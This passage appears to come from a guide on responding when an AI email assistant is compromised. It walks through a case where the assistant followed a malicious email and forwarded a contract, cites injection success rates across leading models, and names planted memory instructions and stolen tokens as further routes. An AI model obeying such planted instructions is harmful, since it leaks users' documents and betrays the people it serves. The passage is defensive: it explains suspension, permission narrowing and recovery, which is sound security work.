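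Whether to narrow a permission or replace the agent depends on which one is at fault. Maria's assistant had permission to send any document to anyone, and any agent with that permission could make the same mistake. Muruaga cites a competition with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models sometimes followed planted instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Switching models would therefore leave the risk in place, while narrowing the permission would remove this way of causing harm.

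Withdrawing one permission does little good if the agent itself has been compromised, because all its permissions are then suspect. For example, an attacker may have its token, someone may have altered its software, or its memory may contain planted instructions.

At 10:03, the IT department can't tell which of these happened, because the forwarded contract looks the same in every case, so it has good reason to suspend everything until it knows the cause. It should pause the assistant instead of deleting its grant, so that the department can restore permissions without a new approval from Maria. Someone in finance can pay the day's invoices by hand. AGENTCAP automatically moves from partial to full revocation as suspicious events accumulate, but after a serious leak it is safer to suspend everything first and then restore capabilities.

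| What the investigation finds | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| The assistant followed one malicious email, and nothing else has changed | Start a new session without that email and restore everything except sending |
| Its memory or notes contain planted instructions | Clear them, check the agents it works with, then restore the same permissions |
| Someone else has its token or has altered its software | Revoke everything, including derived tokens, and rebuild the assistant |
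| The cause is still unknown | Keep payments and code changes suspended, and restore calendar reading if Maria needs it |

The company's other 1,999 employees have assistants with the same broad permission to send mail, but those assistants have shown no sign of compromise. Suspending them all would stop a lot of work without evidence against any of them. The company should keep Maria's assistant fully suspended, but the others should lose only their permission to send mail outside the company.
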